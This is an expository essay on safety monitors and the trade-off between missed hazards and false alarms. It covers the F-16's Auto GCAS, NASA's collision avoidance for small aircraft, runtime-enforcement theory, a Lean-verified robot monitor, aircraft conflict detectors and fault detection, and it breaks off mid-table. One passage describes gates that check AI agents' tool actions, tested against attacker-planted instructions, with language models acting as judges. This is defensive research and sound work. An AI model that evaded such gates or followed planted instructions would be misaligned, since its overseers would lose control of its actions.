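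These interventions may be justified, because under the cost rule for thresholds, acting on an unlikely danger is worthwhile if missing it would do enough harm. A worst-case guarantee, however, ignores probability and treats a one-in-a-billion event like a likely one. A designer can reduce needless interventions by leaving out the rarest disturbances, but the guarantee then no longer covers them.

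### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over the Arizona desert. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio to recover. A cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up". The student couldn't respond, but the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

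Auto GCAS uses the simulated-manoeuvre method. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The F-16 has only this one manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that one is enough because a fighter's powerful engine lets it climb so well.

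Intervening at the last safe moment is better suited to keeping aircraft from hitting the ground than to road traffic. The ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance, so the monitor doesn't have to predict its movement, as it would with pedestrians. The main uncertainties are the aircraft's position and motion and the accuracy of the map, and small buffers can cover much of this uncertainty.

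Its designers ranked their requirements in an unusual order:

1. Do no harm. The system stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack too high. The pilot can interrupt a recovery.
2. Do not interfere. It doesn't act during landings, and the pilot can choose the level of protection or turn it off.
3. Prevent collisions. It starts a recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the threat.

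The F-16's collision-avoidance system ranks avoiding collisions last among its priorities, and that order determines what it does in doubtful cases. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because a "recovery" might pull the aircraft into the ground. The A330's protection in 2008 acted on false readings that had passed its checks. The F-16's designers accepted that their system would miss some hazards in order to make that kind of accident less likely. For example, it may not help a pilot who passes out on the approach to a runway.

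Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. During its development, one pilot predicted that a single false fly-up, an automatic recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

### One and a half seconds

To avoid annoying pilots, the designers needed to know how late pilots start their own recoveries. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the recovery's timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been.

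The researchers measured each moment by the "time available", meaning the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. They used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time available than that, the recovery counts as nuisance-free, because an aware pilot would already have pulled up.

Competent F-16 pilots avoid the last 1.5 seconds anyway, which gives the designers a useful margin. In the car, by contrast, a monitor that acted 1.25 seconds early might override a competent driver. At 400 knots the F-16 covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system can keep a buffer for errors in its map and prediction without interrupting an alert pilot. There would be less room for this buffer in an aircraft whose pilots routinely recovered later.

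Some missions require flying closer to the ground, and for these the pilot can select a "min" mode with smaller buffers. This mode allows low flying without nuisance recoveries but gives less protection than the normal mode. The monitor can't measure whether the pilot is flying low deliberately, and the switch is a simple way for the pilot to supply that information.

The system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, as the pilots had been trained to do. Hobbs and colleagues write that this familiarity also contributed to the pilots' good opinion of the system.

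### The F-16's record

The US Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014. Before installation, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, the last of them over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That is one more of each than in an earlier count by the laboratory, whose most recent save was in July 2020. Flying into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. A retired F-16 pilot who worked there said it had "essentially solved" the problem on the F-16 versions that carry it.

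Counting a save, like calling a defibrillator shock appropriate, requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. That judgment is much better supported here, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive close to the ground has almost no other way to survive. The FAA VAIL Project adds that F-16s had no accidents of this kind in the first eight years after installation, a result that doesn't depend on labelling individual saves. These figures are good evidence that the system protects pilots. They don't include a rate of false fly-ups, so they support the 1.5-second criterion only indirectly, by showing that pilots kept the system on often enough for it to save them.

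The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft eventually. The F-16 version is "actively being expanded and upgraded", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). In December 2026 Israel's defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) identifies the system as Auto GCAS.

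### A version for small aircraft

Private flying could benefit even more. General aviation, which consists mostly of small personal aircraft, accounted for 62% of civil flying hours between 2000 and 2019 but more than 95% of deaths. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that automatic ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of general aviation's fatal accidents, or about 110 deaths a year.

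A small aircraft can't copy the F-16's recovery because certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. In a shallow dive at a given speed, a 2 g pull needs about four times as much height as a 5 g pull, so the gentler recovery has to start earlier, when the danger is less certain. But slow aircraft can turn tightly, so NASA's version simulates three escapes at once: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It acts only when the last remaining one is about to fail. Each added escape enlarges the set of states in which the monitor can safely wait, bringing that set closer to the true kernel.

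Hook and colleagues tested the system for both kinds of error. For missed hazards, they simulated a Cessna 172 in more than 60,000 randomly chosen conditions, varying the speed, bank angle, wind and terrain. The system protected the aircraft in 98.45% of cases. Left-turning escapes succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for right-turning ones, and the system predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns. Many of the failures occurred close to stalling speed in steep mountains, where little can protect an aircraft.

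To test for false alarms, the researchers used recordings of real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. The aircraft broadcast their position and speed about once a second. The researchers estimated quantities missing from the broadcasts, such as bank angle, and fed all the data to the monitor to see when it would have taken over. The monitor was not used on these flights, so the recordings show what happened without its intervention.

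Between January and April 2021, the monitor would have acted at least once in 34% of 8,241 recorded flights, where a gap of more than 30 seconds in the data counted as the start of a new flight. It would have acted 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour. Subtraction from the published counts shows that the 4% of flights with five or more activations account for over 40% of the total.

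Data problems and justified activations may explain some of this, but they are unlikely to explain activations in a third of all flights. The broadcasts contain errors, including sudden drops to almost zero altitude, but these affected less than 1% of flights. The researchers also had no wind measurements. A few activations were arguably justified because the pilot was practising emergency landings and really was very low.

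### Why the alarms cluster near airports

Most of the needless activations happened close to runways, and these were mostly nuisance alarms. An aircraft has to descend to the ground to land, so a monitor that enforces a set distance from terrain can't distinguish a good landing from the start of a crash by height alone. If the rule had no exceptions, every normal approach would violate it.

NASA's designers had added an exception that suppresses activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. Hook and colleagues measured its effect on 2,318 flights from March 2021:

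| | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | 40% of flights | 66% of flights |
| One activation | 32% | 19% |
| Two to four | 20% | 10% |
| Five or more | 7% | 4% |
| Total activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |

The exception removes about half the activations. Many of the rest occur just outside a rectangle, where an aircraft is already low but hasn't reached the runway. Position errors can also make an aircraft on the runway appear to be beside it. Student pilots practising touch-and-go landings, in which they land, take off again at once and circle round to land again, can trigger the monitor at the same spot on each circuit. The exception doesn't suppress activations from practice landings away from any recorded runway.

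These activations could be dangerous as well as annoying. Hook and colleagues warn that an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft. The FAA-sponsored *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), uses "nuisance" only for activations that need no prompt correction by the pilot. It treats an activation as a safety failure if it could become hazardous without prompt correction. A sudden climbing turn just above a runway might well be such a failure.

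Low precision makes this a serious problem. LeClair and colleagues give a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of general aviation. If the system could prevent 26% of them, it would prevent about one fatal accident every 400,000 hours. At two activations an hour, that is roughly 800,000 activations for each fatal accident prevented. The Van Nuys flights included a lot of training, so the typical activation rate may be much lower, and preventing non-fatal crashes is also a benefit. But even with a tenth as many activations, the system would be worthwhile only if an average activation did less than 1/80,000 of the harm of a fatal crash.

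Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of any airstrip instead of inside a strict rectangle. This would probably remove many false alarms but also leave pilots unprotected over a larger area, including any hills near the airport. Delaying activation seems more promising away from runways. Most activations in the simulations happened while the aircraft was still comfortably clear of the terrain, which suggests that the system often acts well before the last safe moment and could use smaller buffers.

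LeClair and colleagues report that in an earlier flight test, a version of the NASA system produced few nuisance activations over 53 flights and 61 hours, including flights near airports. At the Van Nuys rate, there would have been about 120. The two tests used different software versions, and the test aircraft measured its motion with its own instruments, while Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct motion from broadcasts. The test crews also included people who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems, whereas many of the recorded pilots were apparently students repeatedly circling the same runway.

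## Proving that a monitor acts only when its rule is broken

NASA's collision-avoidance system for small aircraft often activated near runways because its rule required more height than a landing aircraft has. Software that applied this rule correctly would have activated there too. Other false alarms happen because the software misapplies a sensible rule, and a mathematical proof can show that this never happens.

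Computer scientists call this field runtime enforcement. A program or machine proposes a sequence of actions, and the monitor outputs the sequence that takes place. A rule sorts all possible sequences into those that obey it and those that break it.

### Soundness and transparency

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines two requirements for such a monitor. Let M(σ) be the monitor's output when the program proposes the sequence σ.

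- Soundness: for every σ, M(σ) obeys the rule.
- Transparency: for every σ that obeys the rule, M(σ) = σ.

A looser version of transparency requires only that M(σ) be equivalent to σ, under whatever definition of equivalence suits the system.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a policy that prevents leaks by forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and stops any attempt to send after it. If the program attempts "send, read, read", the monitor allows all three actions. If the program attempts "send, read, send", the monitor stops the second send, so the output is "send, read".

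Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor could be sound here by blocking every action or transparent by allowing every action.

If a hazard means that the next action would break the rule, soundness prevents missed hazards and transparency prevents false alarms. Schneider's monitor achieves both because it observes every action and the rule clearly determines whether each one is allowed.

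Transparency protects only sequences that obey the rule from start to finish. Suppose the program tries to read, send, and then save. Schneider's monitor halts the program when it tries to send, so the user's work is never saved. The monitor is still transparent because the full sequence would have broken the rule. Transparency doesn't require the monitor to block only the message, though doing so would be just as sound and less disruptive.

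### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor limited to observing a program's steps and halting it can enforce only "safety properties". A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a specific step and nothing afterwards can repair it. The rule about sending messages is a safety property.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every customer who pays eventually receives the service", because however long the customer has waited, the service may still arrive. It can enforce a weaker rule, that the only action a seller may take after accepting payment is to provide the service. But a seller who takes the money and then does nothing obeys that rule.

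Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting a program, because time keeps passing after the program halts. A car's monitor has a similar problem with the rule "stay at least 10 metres from the car in front", since it can't stop the other driver from braking.

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and release them later. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The monitor simulates each payment but holds it until the program attempts the confirmation, then releases both. If the program obeys the rule, its output is unchanged, and no unconfirmed payment goes out.

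This works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Braking is similar, because a brake command sent two seconds late has a different effect. Monitors for machines are therefore mostly limited to safety properties.

### The most permissive supervisor

In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out what a monitor, which they called a supervisor, can do when some events are beyond its control. It can block controllable events, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a part breaking.

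Suppose a furnace drops castings onto a table that has room for one, and a crane takes them away. The supervisor can stop the furnace from starting a cycle but can't stop the casting from dropping once the cycle has begun. The rule is that a casting must never land on an occupied table.

The supervisor's designer finds the dangerous states by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the rule is already broken.
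2. Mark every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a marked state, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
3. Have the supervisor block every controllable event that leads into a marked state.

Here, any state in which the furnace is running above an occupied table is marked, because the casting may drop before the crane arrives. The supervisor therefore blocks the furnace from starting while the table is occupied and allows everything else.

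A set K of event sequences that contains all the earlier stages of its members is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. That is, if s is in K and an uncontrollable event u can follow s, then s followed by u is also in K. The union of any number of controllable sets is also controllable, so there is a largest controllable set that obeys the rule. The supervisor that allows exactly this set is maximally permissive, because one that allowed any sequence outside it could not guarantee the rule. This supervisor is the equivalent, for systems that change in separate steps, of the least restrictive monitor that keeps a car inside its viability kernel.

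Even a maximally permissive supervisor can intervene needlessly. The sequence "start the furnace, clear the table, drop the casting" obeys the rule, but the supervisor blocks the first step if the table is occupied. The supervisor is therefore not transparent. No sound supervisor could be, because when the furnace starts, nobody can be sure that the crane will arrive in time. For this reason, *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* replaces transparency with the weaker requirement that the monitor keep controllable events in their original order and let uncontrollable ones through immediately.

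A better model can remove some of these interventions. If a cycle takes 60 seconds and the crane always clears the table within 20, a supervisor whose model includes those times can let the furnace start. If the crane then breaks down, the proof no longer applies, and a casting may land on an occupied table.

### A robot monitor proved in Lean

*LeanSafeHRC*, the monitor for robots that work beside people, includes a proof about how severely it responds, which transparency does not cover. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can both run a program and check proofs about it. The theorems therefore apply to the code that makes the decisions, so nobody has to show separately that the code matches a mathematical model.

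At each check, the monitor receives six inputs: the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the force of any contact, the robot's operating mode, whether anyone is present, and whether an emergency signal is on. It first classifies the risk as safe, warning or danger by comparing the distance with two thresholds. The other inputs can raise this level but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, excessive force to at least danger, and the emergency signal to emergency.

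The policy then lists which actions are permissible at each level, and the monitor takes the mildest.

| Assessed risk | Permitted actions | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Continue, slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Continue |
| Warning | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

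The three main theorems are that the monitor always takes an action the policy permits, that it lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the assessed risk is safe, and that no permitted action is less severe than the one it takes.

These theorems are mathematically simple, since the code only looks up one action for each level. They are still useful because they cover every combination of readings and thresholds, while the accompanying case study runs only seven scenarios.

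The proofs don't cover how readings get from the robot's sensors to the monitor, or whether the thresholds are sensible. Whoever installs the monitor has to check both. All three theorems would still hold with a stop distance of one kilometre, but the robot would stop whenever someone was in the workspace.

More reasonable thresholds can cause false alarms too. Suppose the stop distance is 1 metre, and a worker 0.9 metres from the robot is walking away. The robot stops, although slowing down might have been enough. The monitor can't distinguish a worker who is leaving from one who is approaching, because its readings don't include the direction of movement and it evaluates each moment separately. How often this would happen is unknown, because the monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data.

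### Aircraft alerts and the planned turn

The conflict detectors that alert pilots and air traffic controllers typically look five minutes ahead, and the usual rule is that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Because the rule includes a forecast, a proof can cover more than the current readings.

The forecast is simplest if both aircraft fly straight at constant speed. Let s be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, v its relative horizontal velocity, and s_z and v_z the vertical equivalents. The aircraft lose separation if, at some time t between now and the look-ahead time T,

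|s + tv| < D and |s_z + tv_z| < H,

where D is 5 nautical miles and H is 1,000 feet. The square of the horizontal distance is a quadratic in t, so the times when the aircraft are too close horizontally form a single interval, and the quadratic formula gives its ends. The times when they are too close vertically form another interval. The detector raises an alert if the two intervals overlap before T.

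*Formal Verification of Conflict Detection Algorithms for Arbitrary Trajectories* (Narkawicz and Muñoz, 2012) describes computer-checked proofs that detectors for straight-line flight raise an alert if and only if the aircraft would lose separation within the look-ahead time. The paper calls the absence of missed conflicts soundness and the absence of false alerts completeness. An algorithm that instead tests the predicted positions at fixed steps can miss a brief conflict between two steps.

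NASA has a similar proof for DAIDALUS, software that helps remote pilots keep uncrewed aircraft "well clear" of other traffic by showing them which changes of direction to avoid. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2015), in *DAIDALUS*, report a theorem that the software marks a change of direction as a conflict exactly when, after making that change, the aircraft would stop being well clear within the look-ahead time. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the software, so the researchers compared the model with the actual programs in 95 difficult encounters. The model and the programs disagreed in less than 0.1% of the time steps examined. DAIDALUS is now part of a US standard for uncrewed aircraft, according to NASA.

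A detector proved correct for straight-line flight can still raise a false alarm if a pilot is about to turn. Suppose two airliners at the same height are 56 nautical miles apart and flying directly towards each other, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. If both kept flying straight, they would be closer than the required 5 miles in 3.2 minutes, so the detector raises an alert. But one of them is due to turn left by 90 degrees in a minute. With a normal bank angle of 25 degrees, it will pass about 20 miles from the other aircraft.

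The alert is correct under the rule, because straight-line flight would break separation. It is a false alarm only because the aircraft won't fly straight. A planned turn can also cause a missed hazard if it takes the aircraft towards traffic it would otherwise have passed safely.

Narkawicz and Muñoz developed a verified method that also works for turns and other curved paths, so a detector could use the planned route, but it would then depend on the pilot following that route. In the example this would be fairly safe, because if the turn didn't begin on time, the aircraft would still be 40 miles apart and have more than two minutes before losing separation. With less time to spare, the detector might have to raise the alert before anyone could tell whether the pilot would turn.

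The other pilot's plans are harder to know. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) studies a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision is near. Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft would hold its course. The paper proves conditions under which a pilot can always avoid a collision even if the other aircraft manoeuvres, within limits. This is a much stronger guarantee against missed hazards, but a monitor that alerted whenever those conditions were about to fail would also alert for many aircraft that were never going to turn.

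### Rules for AI agents

Some AI agents can send emails, move money and edit files, and many of these actions cannot be undone. Developers therefore often put a monitor, called a gate, between the agent and its tools to check each action before it takes effect.

Ray proves that such a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can work out, from what the agent has already done, whether the next action would break it. This rules out the payment-and-confirmation rule, because the gate can't hold back a payment without blocking an agent that was about to confirm it, and can't reverse the payment once it has gone through. The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any factual questions in the rule.

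Ray considers an assistant with three rules:

- Never transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day.
- Send nothing after the user revokes access.
- Never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.

A gate can enforce the spending cap by keeping a running total, and the ban on sending after revocation by remembering the revocation. It can do both without blocking any action that obeys these rules. The email rule is harder to enforce because someone or something has to judge whether a message contains personal information. Usually another language model does this, and it makes mistakes.

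When the judge can make mistakes, the trade-off between misses and false alarms returns. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result, to find the lowest false-alarm rate that any gate can achieve with the available evidence at a given miss rate. The gate that achieves this rate blocks an action when the evidence is sufficiently more likely under a violation than under compliance.

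Blocking actions that obey the rule can keep an agent from completing its tasks. Ray tested an agent on office-style tasks, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. A strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of actions, and the agent still completed 24% of tasks. The strict gate prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the lighter gate had no clear effect on attacks. But without a gate, attacks succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs, so most of the actions that the strict gate blocked were probably harmless.

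A guarantee that covers only missed violations can lead to more false alarms. Ray had 23 language models judge 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones, and used half of the examples to set a threshold that would keep the miss rate below 5%. For every model, the resulting threshold blocked everything. This was largely because each half contained only 17 or 18 malicious instructions, and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee a 5% limit, even if the model catches all of them. With a 10% limit, one of the better models missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of ordinary ones.

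Developers have to run an agent with the gate switched on to measure how many interventions it takes to prevent every violation, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Running the gate silently and counting the actions it would have blocked misses this effect. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate, and whose gates have identical error rates. After a block, one agent stops, while the other tries something else that breaks the rule, so the second agent's gate has to keep intervening.

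### When the rule is stricter than the hazard

A monitor that applies its rule perfectly raises an alarm whenever the rule calls for one, and at no other time. It still raises a false alarm when the rule calls for an alarm but there is no real hazard, and it misses any real hazard for which the rule doesn't call for an alarm. Reducing either kind of error requires a better rule, because proving that the monitor follows its current rule doesn't change when that rule calls for an alarm.

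The well-clear rule in DAIDALUS shows how much R and H can differ. By default, two aircraft break the rule when they are within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, or sometimes earlier if they are closing fast. Cleaveland and colleagues describe a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An alert about two aircraft that will pass 3,000 feet apart at the same height is correct under the well-clear rule but a false alarm if the hazard is a near mid-air collision. Muñoz and colleagues explain that the larger distance is also meant to keep pilots and controllers from becoming concerned, so whether the alert is false depends on which harm the monitor is supposed to prevent.

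Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. Their simulated car must stay more than 10 metres behind a car driving at a constant 50 km/h. To ensure this, their rule lets the simulated car accelerate only when the gap is more than 100 metres. Nine seconds into the simulation, the gap is 79 metres, and the monitor blocks the controller's command to accelerate.

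That refusal came much earlier than necessary. The published distances imply that the car was closing on the one in front at about 5.5 metres per second, and it could accelerate or brake at up to 3 metres per second squared. It could have accelerated fully for another three seconds and then braked without the gap falling below 14 metres. The monitor did have to step in eventually, because the controller was faulty and the gap fell below 10 metres when the car ran without a monitor. But the monitor would also have refused a competent driver who wanted to accelerate for a second.

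Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. This gives engineers a reason to choose strict rules, but he warns that the extra strictness may forbid harmless behaviour.

### Inspecting and correcting the rule

Supporters of these methods can reply that people can at least read a written rule and correct it. If the robot stops for a worker who is walking away, an engineer can find the threshold responsible and use recorded data to check what a different one would have done. The theorems in LeanSafeHRC hold for all thresholds, so changing a threshold doesn't require a new proof.

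Good evidence shows that careful inspection finds mistakes. When researchers were choosing a definition of "well clear", they required that two aircraft flying straight should lose well-clear status for at most one continuous period. Otherwise, an alert could disappear and then return even though neither pilot had done anything. According to NASA, formal checks of requirements like this helped eliminate two of the three proposed definitions. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (2021) reports that engineers who added formal assumptions and expectations to monitoring rules for aircraft found safety-critical errors, including wrong default values and faulty algorithms.

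Inspecting the rule helps only if the monitor's code matches it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves this match for monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental vehicles. The tool found several bugs in the program that translates Copilot into C code. One bug made a function that returns the sign of a number give 1 for zero instead of 0, which an engineer could not have noticed by reading the original rule.

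Ray proves that if a rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a rule would ever forbid anything. An algorithm can do this if the language is restricted so that counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed number. The restricted language can still express spending caps and revoked access, so agent designers can often accept the restriction to keep their rules checkable.

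Connecting the words in a rule to events in the world is harder. Schneider's rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send one, and some of these may be obscure. If the definition is too broad, the monitor will block harmless actions. Finding such errors requires knowledge of the program as well as the rule.

Correcting a rule may also require information that the monitor doesn't have. To avoid needless stops, an engineer could let the robot keep moving slowly when a worker is walking away, but the monitor would then have to measure the worker's direction reliably. If it mistook someone approaching for someone leaving, it would let the robot keep moving when it should stop.

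## When the monitor cannot see the hazard directly

The robot's monitor could tell whether a worker is approaching or leaving by comparing two successive distance readings. Other hazards are harder to detect because they don't affect the monitor's readings until it is too late. When a car passes a parked van, the car's sensors may give the same readings whether the pavement behind the van is empty or a child there is about to run into the road.

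No algorithm can get both of these cases right. The argument has three premises:

1. The monitor decides only from its readings, so identical readings lead to identical decisions.
2. A safe history and a hazardous one produce identical readings up to a certain moment.
3. The monitor has to decide by that moment, because a later alarm would not help.

The monitor therefore either raises an alarm in both cases or stays silent in both. An alarm is false if the pavement is empty, and staying silent misses the hazard if the child is there. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability x on these readings, it has probability x of a false alarm when the pavement is empty and probability 1 − x of missing the hazard when the child is there, and these always add up to one.

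To avoid this result, the designer has to make one of the argument's premises false. A camera across the street could make the readings differ, and driving more slowly past the van would let the monitor decide later, once the child is visible. A faster computer or a larger neural network wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the monitor gets from readings to a decision.

### A distance sensor with a half-metre error

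Sensor error causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose any object less than 10 metres away is a hazard, and the sensor's distance readings are off by at most 0.5 metres. A safe object at exactly 10 metres can give a reading as low as 9.5, so a monitor that raises an alarm only for readings below 9.5 never raises a false one. A hazardous object just under 10 metres away can give a reading of almost 10.5, so a monitor that raises an alarm for every reading below 10.5 misses no hazards.

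| Alarm if the reading is below | True distances with possible false alarms | True distances with possible misses |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 m | None | 9 m up to 10 m |
| 10 m | 10 m up to 10.5 m | 9.5 m up to 10 m |
| 10.5 m | 10 m up to 11 m | None |

If hazards can occur at any distance below 10 metres, a single monitor can avoid both missed hazards and false alarms only if no object is ever at a true distance of at least 10 but less than 11 metres. An object at 10.9 metres and one at 9.95 can both give a reading of 10.4, so the monitor has to treat them alike. Without objects in that band, every reading below 10.5 comes from a hazard and every other reading comes from a safe object.

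The gap between hazardous and safe distances has to be twice the error bound because the sensor may read half a metre too high at a hazardous distance and half a metre too low at a safe one. Some machines, such as a gate that latches at each end of its travel, have such a gap. The gate rests either fully open or fully closed, and a crude sensor can tell which. A moving car has no gap because it passes through every distance on its way to the obstacle.

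The 10.5-metre threshold hardly matters for a car at 20 metres per second, which crosses the band from 11 to 10 metres in a twentieth of a second, so the monitor acts at most that much too early. But a car creeping forward in a queue could easily stop inside the band, and then the alarm would be false.

### Declaring a fault only when nothing else fits

Often the monitor has to infer a hidden fault, such as a damaged engine, from how the machine moves. Set-membership fault detection tracks every fault-free behaviour that could have produced the readings, given assumed bounds on disturbances and sensor errors. It declares a fault only when no such behaviour remains.

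Suppose a healthy boat engine, at a certain setting, should add 2 metres per second of speed in ten seconds. Waves and sensor errors together can change the measured gain by up to 0.2 metres per second. If the engine delivers a share θ of its normal thrust, it should add 2θ, so a measured gain g is possible only if 2θ lies between g − 0.2 and g + 0.2.

The first measurement, 2.1, means θ is at least 0.95. The second, 1.9, only requires θ to be at least 0.85, so the values that fit both are still 0.95 to 1. Then a rope wraps round the propeller and the measured gain falls to 1.2, which requires θ to be between 0.5 and 0.7. No value fits all three measurements, so the monitor declares a fault.

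This can't be a false alarm as long as the bounds hold. If the engine hasn't changed, its actual θ fits every measurement, so the set of possible values is never empty.

Avoiding false alarms this way makes the monitor miss small faults. In the boat, a loss of thrust of up to 5% never triggers an alarm, because the new θ is still in the range that fitted the earlier measurements. The next measurement is certain to reveal a loss of more than 25%, but waves may hide a loss between 5% and 25%. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) describes the same limit for networks of connected systems, where a threshold that excludes false alarms leaves faults smaller than the model's uncertainty undetectable. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as when an autopilot opens the throttle further to make up for lost thrust.

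*Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa, 2024) applies the method to a simulated uncrewed vessel with three thrusters. When the bounds left out sensor noise, the set of possible values became empty several times while every thruster was healthy, triggering a false alarm each time. There were no false alarms once the bounds included the noise. The simulation drew its disturbances and noise from within the assumed bounds, so it confirms that the method works as designed but can't show whether the disturbances and noise on a real vessel at sea would stay within those bounds.

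The exact set of possible values soon becomes too complicated to store, so the monitor encloses it in a simpler shape. A loose shape includes some values that the data have already ruled out, which delays detection but never causes a false alarm. Tsolakis and colleagues cut the right thruster to 20% of its thrust at 20 seconds. The monitor detected the loss of thrust at 20.56 seconds with a close-fitting shape and at 21 seconds with a plain box.

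### When the bound is wrong

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the sensor's error stays within the assumed bound. If a distance sensor's error sometimes reaches 0.8 metres instead of the assumed 0.5, a safe object at 10.2 metres can give a reading of 9.4 and trigger a false alarm. A designer could guard against this by assuming an error of up to 2 metres and setting the threshold at 8 metres. But if the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, that monitor will always miss an object at 9 metres.

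An empty set means that something in the model is wrong, perhaps the engine or the bound. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) uses similar sets to find an object's position from distance readings. When errors beyond the bounds leave no possible position, the method enlarges the bounds just enough to allow one. That makes sense for finding a position, but enlarging the bounds in a fault monitor would hide real faults, since they also empty the set.

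Some engineers reject fixed bounds. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) calls them a simplification and assumes bell-curve noise, which has no upper limit. Every threshold then allows some false alarms. With ten independent checks a second, an alarm set at three standard deviations from the expected reading would give about 97 false alarms an hour, and one set at five would give about one every two days. The second figure relies on the bell curve being accurate for extremely rare errors, which is hard to check. Engineers can also estimate a bound from recorded data, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability.

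### An icy road and a hidden state

If a monitor can't determine from its readings whether there is a hazard, it can still calculate how likely one is. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) shows how to prove that a monitor raises its alarms at the right level of risk. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states with known probabilities, where an observer sees only a reading that depends on the current state.

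Their small example is a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. From a dry road, it moves to ice with probability 0.9 and slides off the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it moves to a dry road with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and slides off the road with probability 0.25. Once off the road, it stays there. The sensor correctly detects a dry road but reads "icy" both on ice and off the road.

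Three histories could produce the readings "dry, icy, icy":

| Where the car was | Probability | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, ice, ice | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | On the road |
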